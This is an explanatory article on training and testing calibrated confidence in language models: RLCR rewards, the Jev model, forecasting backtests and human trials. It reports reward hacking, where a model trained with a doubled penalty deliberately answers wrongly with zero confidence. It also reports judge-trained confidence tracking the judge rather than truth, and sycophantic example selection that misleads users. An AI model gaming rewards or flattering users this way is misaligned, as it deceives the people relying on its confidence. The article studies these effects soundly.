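However, the correction builds in some over-confidence. With two options and an 80% chance of being right, the average target is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The clinic would treat such a patient at an expected cost of 2, although a referral costs 1. If training matched these targets exactly, this bias would account for about two-thirds of the small model's remaining ECE on the safety tests. With two options, a developer could recover the true probability by doubling the model's figure and subtracting 1.

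### A reward for accuracy and honest confidence

Damani and colleagues, at MIT, had the model write down its confidence q after its answer, and added a Brier penalty to the usual reward. In their method, RLCR, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026,

reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

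p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)².

The last term is zero only when q = p, so the model's average reward is highest when it states its true chance of being right. That reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. In the 30% case, a guess stated with 30% confidence earns 0.09 on average, while the same guess stated with 100% confidence earns −0.40.

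The team trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have reason to doubt its answer. They tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets of factual, scientific and math questions.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUC | Other datasets: accuracy | ECE | AUC |
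|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a separate classifier for confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

With the right-or-wrong reward, stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. RLCR made it much better at this, with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its doubts before stating its confidence lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without that analysis.

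But the fall in ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 exaggerates the benefit to a clinic. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and always stated 62.1% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.235. RLCR's score was 0.21, only about a tenth lower. The model mostly stopped expressing certainty, and improved less at distinguishing answers likely to be wrong from those likely to be right.

The separate classifier, which learned from labelled answers to predict when the model was right, did nearly as well as RLCR on HotpotQA. After training on math problems, the classifier matched RLCR's ECE of 0.10 and ranked the answers better, with an AUC of 0.78 against 0.67. After training on HotpotQA, RLCR did clearly better on unfamiliar datasets, but its ECE there was still 0.21. A clinic whose patients differ from the training cases would need to check such probabilities before using them.

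In these experiments, labels determined which answers were right. If an AI judge decided instead, the same reward would train the model to state the chance that the judge will accept its answer. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. An answer with a 50% chance of being right then has a 60% chance of being accepted, so the model gets the highest expected reward by stating 60%. Its stated confidence could mislead the clinic even if it matched the judge's acceptance rate exactly. Tan and colleagues likewise warn that errors in checking answers may carry over into stated confidence.

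### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

RLCR depends on the balance between its correctness reward and its Brier penalty. Suppose a model's best answer has probability p of being correct, and the model states p as its confidence. If the Brier penalty counts double, that answer scores p − 2p(1 − p) on average, which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. The model would then score higher by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0, which scores 0. If a logarithmic penalty replaces the Brier penalty and isn't doubled, the deliberately wrong answer scores higher whenever p is below about 0.65.

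Tan and colleagues tested whether models learn to do this. The table shows the percentage accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on two sets of math problems and a version of HotpotQA with paragraphs removed.

| Reward | BigMath, hard | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3 | 62.7 | 21.0 | 53.1 |
| Correctness and Brier (RLCR) | 31.2 | 63.2 | 20.3 | 51.1 |
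| Correctness and double Brier | 31.9 | 53.0 | 9.6 | 0.0 |
| Correctness and logarithmic | 27.5 | 20.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Brier only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With the double Brier penalty, the model lost more than half of its correct answers on hard HotpotQA questions but only about a sixth on easy ones. Late in training, it sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. A developer who looked only at calibration would approve of this, because a model that is always wrong and always states a confidence of 0 has a perfect expected calibration error (ECE).

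The theory doesn't predict every result. The double penalty did no clear harm on BigMath, although the model was usually wrong on the hard problems. But one reward that gives no incentive for deliberate errors, and penalizes confident mistakes very heavily, reduced accuracy on easy DeepMath problems from 53% to 33%. Developers therefore need to check accuracy as well as calibration, even with a sound reward.

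A developer can also adapt the reward to the thresholds that users are likely to apply. RLCR's reward, like the Brier score, weights all thresholds equally. Tan and colleagues prove that other weightings also give no incentive for deliberate errors, as long as no weight is negative. A developer who expects clinics to use thresholds between 0.8 and 0.95 could give that range more weight.

### A model sold for calibrated decisions

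Jev, a model that TypeSafe AI released in early access on 15 September 2026, returns probabilities instead of text. A program sends Jev information and a set of questions, and Jev returns the probability that a statement is true, or a probability for each of several options. Tom's Hardware's *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs* describes a program that asks whether a customer wants a refund and continues only if Jev's confidence is above 85%.

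TypeSafe calls its training method reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), the method aims for answers given a probability of 80% to be right about 80% of the time. In a talk before the launch, chief executive Diogo Almeida said the method wasn't a form of training on verifiable correctness, but AI Engineer notes that he disclosed neither the algorithm nor any reliability results. Tests of Jev can therefore show whether its probabilities are useful, but not which kind of reward made them useful.

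One customer, the recruitment marketplace Jack & Jill, uses Jev to cut 6,000 candidates for each job to 2,000. TypeSafe reported that across 150 jobs, Jev's shortlists kept 94.6% of the candidates hiring managers later asked to meet, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's kept 93.9%. Chance could explain the difference. The comparison also doesn't test calibration, because choosing the top 2,000 requires only a ranking.

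In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested Jev's probabilities by asking it to detect failures by other AI models, such as deception or leaks of private information, in 7,193 cases from 44 benchmarks. On the 31 benchmarks suited to a simple yes-or-no question, Jev ranked cases well without any examples from the task, with a median AUC of 0.886.

Jev's calibration looked good only when the researchers pooled the benchmarks, which gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.047. Within single benchmarks, the median ECE was 0.168. A perfectly calibrated model would have had a median of about 0.074, because small samples produce some gaps by chance. Jev's average predicted probability of failure typically missed a benchmark's actual failure rate by about 12 percentage points. It was too high on some benchmarks and too low on others, so the errors largely cancelled out when pooled.

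The same could happen with two clinics of equal size. Suppose a model assigns 0.9 confidence to its answers for patients at both, and is right for 99% of them at one and 81% at the other. It is perfectly calibrated over both clinics combined, but treating these patients at the second clinic leads to an average loss of 1.9 each, compared with 1 for a referral.

Guo and colleagues also fitted a new threshold for each benchmark. They measured F1, which combines the share of failures that Jev caught with the share of its alarms that were right. The median F1 rose from 0.706 at a threshold of 0.5 to 0.822 with a fitted threshold, and to 0.793 with only ten labelled cases to fit on. The gain came from benchmarks with unvalidated labels. On those with validated labels, fitting a threshold lowered F1 from 0.721 to 0.694. The ECE was also higher than chance would predict on six of the eight benchmarks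 with validated labels, so poor labels don't explain the poor calibration.

*Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (Islam, 2026) found a similar pattern in a smaller test of a different task, sorting messages into 77 categories. Jev's answers with a probability of 1.0 were right 97.5% of the time, but those between 0.6 and 0.7 were right only 44% of the time. Rescaling the probabilities with one number, fitted on 50 labelled messages, cut the error by a third.

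### Testing a threshold before relying on it

A developer should set the penalties before seeing any results, because otherwise it is easy to choose penalties that favour the new model. For the clinic, the penalty is still 10 for a wrong treatment and 1 for a referral, so the confidence threshold for treating is 0.9.

The developer then sorts the test cases from most to least confident and calculates the error rate at each level of coverage, the share of cases the model handles. Guo and colleagues found that Jev's median accuracy rose from 79.3% at full coverage to 93.3% when they kept only the half of its decisions furthest from 0.5. Like the AUC, a curve of error against coverage depends only on the order of the cases, so the developer also has to calculate the cost at the threshold the clinic will use.

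Suppose the model gives each of the clinic's 1,000 patients one of four confidence levels: 0.98 for 300 of them, 0.92 for 300, 0.80 for 200 and 0.60 for 200. It is well calibrated on these patients. The clinic then begins to serve a district where patients have more complicated illnesses. The model gives the new patients the same mix of confidence levels, but it is right for only 95%, 84%, 70% and 50% of the patients in the four groups, respectively.

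| Patients treated | Coverage | Errors among treated, original patients | Total cost | Errors among treated, new patients | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 1,000 | – | 1,000 |
| Confidence 0.98 | 30% | 2.0% | 760 | 5.0% | 850 |
| 0.92 and above | 60% | 5.0% | 700 | 10.5% | 1,030 |
| 0.80 and above | 80% | 8.8% | 900 | 15.4% | 1,430 |
| All | 100% | 15.0% | 1,500 | 22.3% | 2,230 |

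At a threshold of 0.9, the clinic treats 600 of its original patients, for a total cost of 700. With the new patients, the same threshold gives a total cost of 1,030, which is worse than referring everyone. The model still ranks the four groups correctly, so raising the threshold to 0.95 lowers the cost to 850. These totals assume that the clinic always follows the threshold, which a program would do but a doctor might not. For a fair comparison, the developer would make the same table for the untrained model, using the share of its samples that agree as its confidence.

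The clinic needs labelled cases from the new district to find the new threshold. Suppose it checks 50 patients for whom the model gave a confidence of 0.92, and the model was right for 42 of them. The model's true accuracy at that confidence could be from about 71% to 92%. Treating these patients is better than referring them only if the accuracy is above 90%, so the clinic can't yet decide. If the model was right for 168 out of 200, the range narrows to about 78% to 88%, and the clinic should refer them.

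Tech Trenches' *The First AI Model That Scared Me Can’t Write a Sentence* describes a test of Jev on 1,105 attempts to plant malicious instructions for AI agents. A program that acted only when Jev was at least 90% certain handled 41.1% of them, about 454, without an error. With a sample that small, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.7%. Someone would also have to deal with the other 651 cases, and the total cost depends on how expensive that is.

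Sometimes a new threshold isn't enough. Guo and colleagues measured how closely Jev's verdicts on responses to harmful requests agreed with those of human annotators, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Jev scored 0.809 overall, close to the 0.811 of the benchmark's usual AI judge. On responses written by GPT-3.5, however, Jev scored only 0.668, while the usual judge scored 0.790. Even the best possible threshold would have raised Jev's score there only to 0.688.

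## Tests on events that had not happened when the model was trained

The clinic can also test a model on patients whose outcomes are not yet known. Neither the policy nor the judge can have memorized those outcomes, and a persuasive explanation can't change whether a patient recovers. Researchers run the same kind of test on elections, prices and sports results. Many of their questions come from prediction markets such as Polymarket, where traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. A price of 70 cents therefore implies a crowd forecast of 70%.

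### Recording the forecast first

The developer freezes the trained and untrained models. On the same day, both models give a probability for each question, such as whether a patient at the clinic will need hospital care within 30 days. Both use the same search tools and the same number of attempts, and the developer stores their answers. Once the outcomes are known, the developer calculates both models' Brier scores and compares them question by question.

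As with the own-vote baseline, the untrained model should get simple improvements. The developer can take the median of several of the model's forecasts and rescale its probabilities with one number fitted on earlier questions.

*FutureWorld* (2026) describes a training system that generates about 2,000 questions a day, stores the model's forecasts and calculates each reward when the event resolves. Because events can take months to resolve, many researchers use a backtest instead. They choose events that happened after the model's release and whose outcomes are now known, and give the model only information from before a chosen date.

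### What training changed

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 resolved Polymarket questions, and later added 100,000 questions generated by a language model. The model was given news headlines from before the forecast date, and its reward was the negative Brier score. They used each question only once, in date order, because on a second pass the model would already have learned the outcome.

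Two newer studies also train the model to find its own evidence. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, had the 106-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air search an archive of dated news and forecast 1,028 events, most of them on several dates before they resolved. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to search the web for evidence on 2,113 questions. Both studies used rewards based on the Brier score.

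In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) used AI feedback instead. They trained another 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on scores from a judge without access to the outcomes, then tested it on live questions.

The table gives results before and after training. For Chai and colleagues, "before" means after supervised fine-tuning but before reinforcement learning.

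| Study and test | Reward | Test size | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, Polymarket | Outcomes | 1,265 questions | – | 0.215 → 0.190 | 0.089 → 0.062 |
| Ye and colleagues, Forecast-Dojo | Outcomes | 230 events | 41.6% → 50.5% | 0.731 → 0.626 | – |
| Ye and colleagues, FutureX | Outcomes | 343 events | 51.3% → 57.9% | 0.612 → 0.528 | – |
| Afifi and colleagues, Polymarket | Outcomes | 265 questions | – | 0.254 after training | 0.185 → 0.128 |
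| Chai and colleagues, Polymarket | Judge | 126 questions | 77.8% → 77.0% | 0.162 → 0.147 | – |
| Chai and colleagues, ForecastBench | Judge | 229 questions | – | 0.192 → 0.151 | – |

(Ye and colleagues add up the squared errors over all possible answers, so their Brier scores can reach 2 and aren't comparable with the others.)

In Turtel's test, the Brier score and calibration both improved. If the gap between forecasts and outcomes were about the same at every level of confidence, better calibration would account for only about 0.004 of the 0.025 improvement in the Brier score. The model therefore probably also got better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. The result in the table combines seven forecasts per question from the trained model, while the untrained model apparently gave only one. But a version trained with a different algorithm reached a Brier score of 0.192, apparently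 with one forecast per question, so combining forecasts can't explain most of the gain.

In Afifi's test, calibration improved a great deal, and the share of questions the model answered rose from 79% to nearly 100%. The model's Brier score was slightly better than the 0.256 of Claude Opus 4.5, a much more expensive model, but no better than the 0.250 a forecaster would get by answering 50% to every question. Market prices did better, scoring 0.189. The test was hard because the team had chosen questions on which traders were still undecided, with prices between 10 and 90 cents.

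Ye's study measured how much training improved the model's search for articles and how much it improved the forecasts made from them. The team collected the articles that the trained and untrained models found, then asked four models to forecast from each set. All four did slightly better with the trained model's articles, by 0.011 to 0.016 in Brier score. Given the same articles, the trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06. Most of the gain therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities more accurately. Even with no articles, the trained model was ahead by 0.035, perhaps because it had learned how often such events happen or had become less over-confident.

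Accuracy can also improve while the Brier score worsens. When Ye and colleagues applied an earlier method, OpenForecaster, to the same GLM model, its accuracy on Forecast-Dojo rose by 1.2 points, but its Brier score worsened from 0.731 to 0.765. Both changes are small compared with the uncertainty. OpenForecaster trains on questions generated from news, and *Curating the Future* reports that such training lowered performance until its team selected the questions carefully.

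### How a good reward can still teach over-confidence

The Brier score rewards honest probabilities, but the training algorithm can still push forecasts toward 0% or 100%. When Turtel and colleagues used ordinary GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. When they stopped dividing each group's rewards by their standard deviation, the share of forecasts below 10% or above 90% fell to 7.9%.

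To see why the division matters, suppose an event has a true chance of 0.7 and the model's forecasts vary between 0.68 and 0.72. The Brier score favours 0.72 by 0.024 if the event happens and 0.68 by 0.056 if it doesn't. The larger difference in the second case balances its lower frequency, which keeps the forecast at 0.7. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two differences equal, so the more frequent outcome pushes the forecasts up. According to Ye's formula for large groups of forecasts, the update's target is then about 0.85 instead of 0.7. Once the forecasts reach 0.85, the target rises to about 0.93.

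In Ye's experiments, the division made the Brier score and log-loss steadily worse during training but left accuracy about the same, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the damage. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that forecasts near 0% or 100% probably mean the model has stopped searching and reasoning properly, and suggests ending training early as one remedy.

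### A judge's scores against real outcomes

A single outcome is a noisy reward because a good forecast can turn out wrong and a good decision can end badly. Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, found that rewarding single outcomes failed when they trained a model to estimate each team's chance of winning an American football game in progress.

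Chai and colleagues use a judge to avoid both the noise and the wait. Their policy researches a question in stages. At the end of each stage except the last, it summarizes its evidence and current probabilities. The judge scores each stage's searches, evidence, reasoning, probabilities and summary. The reward lies between 0 and 1, or is −1 if the policy commits a serious fault such as inventing facts.

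It has been proved that a judge's scores for each stage of a policy's work can reduce noise without changing the average update. The proof assumes that the score for a stage equals the final reward the policy would get on average, given its work so far. The main uncertainty is whether a real judge comes close to this, since a judge that favours tidy reasoning might reward work that doesn't lead to better forecasts.

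Chai and colleagues checked 150 research traces on 30 live questions for errors such as overstated evidence and faulty logic. Forecasts from traces with errors were right about as often as forecasts from traces without them. The team concludes that outcomes can't reveal flawed reasoning. But the finding could also mean that these errors have little effect on forecasts, in which case penalizing them wouldn't help much. Thirty questions are too few to decide between the two explanations.

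Results on the later events give some support for the judge. Training on its scores with the algorithm PPO improved the Brier score on both tests, although on Polymarket the trained model picked the right side in 97 cases instead of 98. All 26 of its forecasts with more than 90% confidence were right, but with so few, the true accuracy at that confidence could be as low as 89%. With GRPO and the same judge, the Brier score improved less, from 0.162 to 0.160 on Polymarket and from 0.192 to 0.176 on ForecastBench.

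Most of the improvement on Polymarket came before the judge was involved. The untrained model scored 0.221, which fell to 0.193 when its research was divided into stages and to 0.162 after fine-tuning. The judge's scores accounted for the final drop of 0.015. When the model worked without stages and received one score for its whole trace, PPO lowered its accuracy on Polymarket from 69.8% to 65.1%, while GRPO raised it to 73.8%.

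These experiments don't show whether training on a judge's scores produces a better forecaster than training on real outcomes. Chai and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include a copy of the model trained on outcomes. No published study appears to have trained identical models on a judge's scores and on outcomes, then compared them on later events. Comparing the improvements in the table doesn't settle this either, because the models, questions and search tools all differ.

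### How the answer can leak into a backtest

A backtest works only if the model has no access to the outcomes. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, show that this condition often fails. When they limited a search to the first nine months of 2024, it returned a page that mentioned a Nobel Prize announced in October. The page was dated January, so a date filter wouldn't have caught it.

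Even correctly dated pages can hint at later events, because today's search engine selects which old pages to show. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently showed the city's Institute of Virology, which became widely known only during the COVID-19 pandemic. Afifi and colleagues had another language model read each search result and remove those that revealed the outcome. Ye and colleagues searched their own archive of dated news instead of the web.

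A model's training data may also extend past the cutoff its developer states. OpenAI gave GPT-4o's knowledge cutoff as October 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told the model its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of a meeting on 15 November. The answer may have been a guess, since newspapers had already discussed a possible visit. Even so, a model's release date is a safer cutoff. For training, Ye and colleagues used only events from after their model's release.

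Selecting questions that have already resolved can also reveal the answer. Suppose a dataset collected in 2025 includes the question "Will this country have a civil war before 2036?" The question could have resolved by then only if the war had happened, so the answer must be yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset, and at least 10% in another, could be answered without forecasting for reasons like this. Turtel and colleagues avoided the problem by testing only on questions that were due to close before they collected the data.

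Questions written after the event can also give away the answer. One dataset made from news reports asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Nobody would have asked this beforehand, so the question suggests that the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues trained a small model from 2021 on such questions without giving it any articles. It chose the right answer from four options up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A developer can run the same check on any set of test questions.

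Finally, the model may copy the market price. When Afifi and colleagues showed the price to all their models, the Brier scores ranged from 0.186 to 0.215, close to the market's 0.189. Hiding the price made each model's score worse by 0.04 to 0.075, several times more than any effect of training they measured. A developer could therefore reverse a ranking by choosing which models see the price. Paleka and colleagues recommend measuring how much a model improves on the crowd's forecast, so that a model gets no credit for copying it.

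### How many events are enough

The number of questions needed depends on how much the difference between the two models' Brier scores varies from one question to the next. If s is the standard deviation of that difference and d is the average gain to be detected, the test needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

independent questions. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain. With s = 0.15 and d = 0.01, the test needs about 1,770 questions.

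With the same standard deviation, a test with 265 questions can reliably detect only gains of about 0.026 or more. Afifi's trained model led Claude Opus 4.5 by 0.002, so the test can't show which is better. Chai's 126 Polymarket questions can detect a gain of about 0.037, more than twice the 0.015 gain measured after training on the judge's scores. The 0.041 gain on ForecastBench is larger than the 0.028 that its 229 questions can detect.

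The assumed standard deviation may be too low for comparisons between very different models. In Turtel's test, one trained model beat OpenAI's o1 by 0.010 on 1,265 questions, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. This implies a standard deviation of at least about 0.17, which would raise the number of questions needed to about 2,270.

Events are also rarely independent. A single election can decide dozens of questions about taxes, tariffs and appointments. Suppose the questions come in groups of ten, and the differences within each group have a correlation of 0.2. The test then needs 2.8 times as many questions, or almost 5,000, by the formula used earlier for panels of judges. Asking about the same event on several dates adds even less information. Ye and colleagues had 797 forecasts but only 230 events, so they calculated their intervals by resampling whole events.

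When questions are correlated, a model can also score well by gambling. A model that treats an uncertain election as decided will do very well on all the related questions if it is right and very badly if it is wrong. Among many models with different biases, one is likely to have guessed correctly, and it may score higher than a better forecaster whose probabilities reflected its uncertainty. Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend testing over several separate periods.

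### What betting profit adds

Turtel and colleagues also simulated bets. For each question, the model bought one share of "yes" if its probability was above the market price, or one share of "no" if it was below, and paid an extra cent for costs. The trained model made a profit of $52 on bets costing $433, and o1 made $39. The untrained model made a smaller profit.

Profit depends on the betting rule as well as on the forecasts. Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.60 and the price is 55 cents. One model forecasts 0.57 and another 0.95. Each buys one share, with an expected profit of 4 cents after costs, although their expected Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.36 (lower is better). A rule that staked more when the forecast was further from the price would have penalized the second model's overconfidence. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) notes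 that M6, a large forecasting competition, had already shown that predicting well and making profitable decisions are different things.

Profit is also noisy. Chance would move the total from 1,265 independent one-share bets by about $14 in either direction, based on the market's Brier score of 0.151. A profit of $52 is therefore unlikely to be luck, but the $13 lead over o1 might be, because chance would also move the difference between the two models by about $14 if they took opposite sides on a quarter of the questions.

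The trained model paid 34 cents per share on average, so it tended to bet on outcomes that traders considered unlikely. If such outcomes happened unusually often in that period, almost any cautious model would have profited. A rule that always bought the cheaper side would be a useful control. The simulation also included every market with any trading, so some prices in quiet markets may have been out of date.

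Most of the profit came from questions priced between 40 and 60 cents, where the model's bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. The market's forecasts were still better overall. A model can therefore add useful information in uncertain cases even if it shouldn't replace the market.

### Live benchmarks in September 2026

ForecastBench releases new questions every two weeks and scores the forecasts when the events resolve. On the 229 questions that had resolved by 16 September, Chai's PPO-trained model scored 0.151 (lower is better), beating the much larger Kimi K2.6 at 0.175 and GPT-5.5 at 0.184. On FutureX, which collects questions from 195 websites, Kimi K2.6 gave the exact answer 84.7% of the time over three weeks in September, the best result in the comparison. Chai and colleagues didn't include the newer GPT-5.6, so these results don't show the best that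 current models can do.

On the 126 Polymarket questions, the market scored 0.134 and Chai's model scored 0.147. Chai and colleagues describe people as clearly ahead, but a difference of about 0.01 on so few questions could easily be chance. In Turtel's older and larger test, the market led by 0.039, which chance can't explain. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, the forecasting company Mantic claims that the top AI systems are approaching the accuracy of the best human forecasters on geopolitics and current affairs.

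In a live test, a model can't look up the outcome, but if it can search the web, it may still find the market price. The choice of questions also limits what we can conclude from the scores. In the version of ForecastBench that Paleka and colleagues examined, half of the 6,402 questions came from one database of armed conflicts and followed two fixed templates. Success on these questions is weak evidence of how well a model would do with a clinic's patients.

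### Forecasts that change what happens

In all these tests, the forecast has little or no effect on the event, but a clinic's forecasts are supposed to affect what happens to patients. Suppose the model gives each of 100 patients a 40% chance of developing pneumonia, which is correct if they are left untreated. The clinic treats them all, and only 10 fall ill. The model's Brier score is 0.18, which is worse than the 0.09 a model would have scored by forecasting 10%.

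If the developer then trains the model on these outcomes, the model will learn to forecast 10% for such patients. A clinic that relied on the new forecast might stop treating them, and 40 would fall ill. Xu and colleagues list this feedback between forecasts and outcomes as a problem that future work has to solve. To choose well, the clinic needs to know what would happen to each patient with and without treatment, but it observes only one of the two.

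## Trials with people, and records of past decisions

Forecasting tests show whether a model's probabilities are good. But if the clinic's model only advises, a doctor makes the decision and may ignore good advice or follow bad advice. Training then improves care only if doctors make better decisions as a result. Researchers can measure this by experimenting with people, or try to infer it from records of past decisions.

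### Advice that raises confidence but not accuracy

*The Explanation Makes Sense* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, February 2026) reports an experiment in which 124 people classified short news extracts as left, center or right. Each person classified three extracts and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw GPT-4o's label with an explanation, and answered again. The reference label was the political leaning that the website AllSides assigns to the publisher.

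People agreed with the reference label 47% of the time both before and after seeing GPT-4o's answer. Nineteen answers moved to the reference label and 19 moved away from it. GPT-4o matched the labels in only 49% of cases, so its good and bad advice cancelled out. When it matched, people's agreement with the labels rose from 68% to 76%, and when it didn't, their agreement fell from 26% to 18%. But their confidence rose by about the same amount in both situations (0.46 and 0.45 points).

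From these figures, we can roughly estimate that if people reacted the same way to a model that matched the labels 90% of the time, its advice would raise their own agreement with the labels by about 6.5 points. By the same calculation, training that made the model 5 points more accurate would raise people's agreement by only 0.8 points, because people mostly keep their first answer.

People changed 37 of 186 answers after a three-point explanation and 14 of 186 after a single sentence. A judge that rewards longer explanations could therefore make a model more persuasive without making it more accurate.

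No group answered a second time without AI help, so some of the rise in confidence may come from rereading. But rereading wouldn't explain why agreement with GPT-4o rose from 61% to 72%. The labels are also debatable, because two trained researchers who classified the same extracts matched them 90% and 82% of the time.

### Agreeable evidence

An assistant can mislead people without saying anything false, by choosing examples that fit what they already believe. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) show that this happens even to someone who reasons perfectly but doesn't know how the assistant chose the examples.

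Suppose a doctor thinks an infection is equally likely to be viral or bacterial, and that a certain finding occurs in 80% of viral cases and 20% of bacterial ones. Learning whether this patient has the finding moves the doctor's belief that the infection is viral to 80% or 20%, and raises belief in the true cause from 50% to 68% on average. An agreeable assistant instead asks which cause the doctor suspects and describes a typical case of it. The doctor mistakes this for evidence about the patient, so belief in the suspected cause rises to 68% on average, whether or not the suspicion is right, and approaches certainty with more such examples. Averaged over many doctors, half of whom suspect each cause, belief in the true cause stays at 50%.

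To test this, Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people for a game in which they had to discover a rule about three numbers. Everyone started with 2-4-6, and the rule was that all three numbers are even. Over three rounds, players stated their guess and their confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-5.1 then showed them another sequence that obeyed the rule. The researchers randomly assigned players to five groups and gave the model different instructions for each.

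| How the model chose sequences | Players who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a fixed list | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the player's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the player's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instruction | 5.9% | +5.4 |

(The fifth group's model had instructions to be enthusiastic and validating, and 11.8% of its players found the rule.)

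The fivefold difference between random sequences and the ordinary chatbot comes from a comparison the researchers hadn't planned. One comparison they had planned, between sequences that fit the player's guess and sequences that contradicted it, showed no clear difference in how often players found the rule. The evidence on confidence is stronger. Among players who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points in those who saw fitting sequences and fell by 15.8 points in those who saw contradicting ones.

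The experiment changed the model's instructions, not its training, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning causes the problem. Batista and Griffiths list training on human ratings as one of several possible causes. Because the problem arose even though every sequence in the game was a correct example of the rule, a developer should measure what users conclude as well as whether each of the model's statements is true.

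### Feedback that corrects errors and feedback that adds them

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, studied a decision people make when they can't check the AI's work. The 72 participants, English speakers who knew little or no Spanish, saw Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance and decided whether each was safe to share with a neighbour or needed checking by someone bilingual. Bilingual annotators had judged ten of the 20 translations safe. Participants decided first without help and then with one of four kinds of feedback, assigned at random.

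Two kinds of feedback assessed the translation's quality, one by highlighting suspected errors and the other through a language model's explanation of what was right or wrong. The other two let people compare the meanings themselves. One was a translation of the Spanish back into English. The other was a list of questions about the text, with answers from the original beside answers from the back-translation.

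| Feedback | Right decisions before | Right decisions after | Wrong decisions corrected | Right decisions reversed | Helpfulness rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 59.3% | 64.7% | 14.4% | 10.0% | 3.83 |
| Model's explanation | 63.4% | 69.3% | 19.2% | 13.3% | 4.39 |
| Back-translation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 18.9% | 7.2% | 4.39 |
| Questions and answers | 65.9% | 76.5% | 18.9% | 7.8% | 4.39 |

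The fourth and fifth columns give shares of all decisions. Participants corrected as many errors with the model's explanations as with the question table, but they also abandoned more correct decisions. They didn't notice the difference, and gave three of the four kinds of help the same average rating for helpfulness. A developer who trained a feedback system on such ratings would have no reason to prefer the version that led to better decisions.

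Accuracy also doesn't show which errors people make. With the question table, people wrongly approved 31% of the unsafe translations and sent 15% of the safe ones for an unnecessary check. Asking for a check every time would be better than relying on these decisions if sharing an unsafe translation is more than about 2.7 times as bad as an unnecessary check. For public health guidance it probably is, so even the best feedback in the study may not have justified letting people decide alone.

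As in the news experiment, nobody made a second decision without feedback. The comparison between kinds of feedback avoids this problem because every group made a second decision. But each group had only about 18 people, and none of the three experiments compared a model before and after training.

### A field trial of the training step

A trial that isolates the effect of reinforcement learning has to give some people the model from before that training and others the model from after it. Meta did this with a tool that rewrites advertisements. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) describe randomly assigning 34,849 US advertisers to one of two models for ten weeks in 2024. Both models started from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat and learned to imitate example rewrites, but only one, AdLlama, then went through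 reinforcement learning.

AdLlama's reward came from Facebook users' clicks. Advertisers had long tested several texts for the same advertisement, keeping the image and the target audience fixed. Jiang and colleagues paired these texts and marked the one with the higher click rate as preferred. They trained a reward model on the pairs and used it to train AdLlama, with a penalty for long texts.

The advertisers who had AdLlama had a click rate of about 3.3%, compared with 3.1% for the others, a relative gain of 6.7% (95% interval from about 0.7% to 13%). They also created more variations of their advertisements (19.9 on average, compared with 16.8), but about the same number of advertisements.

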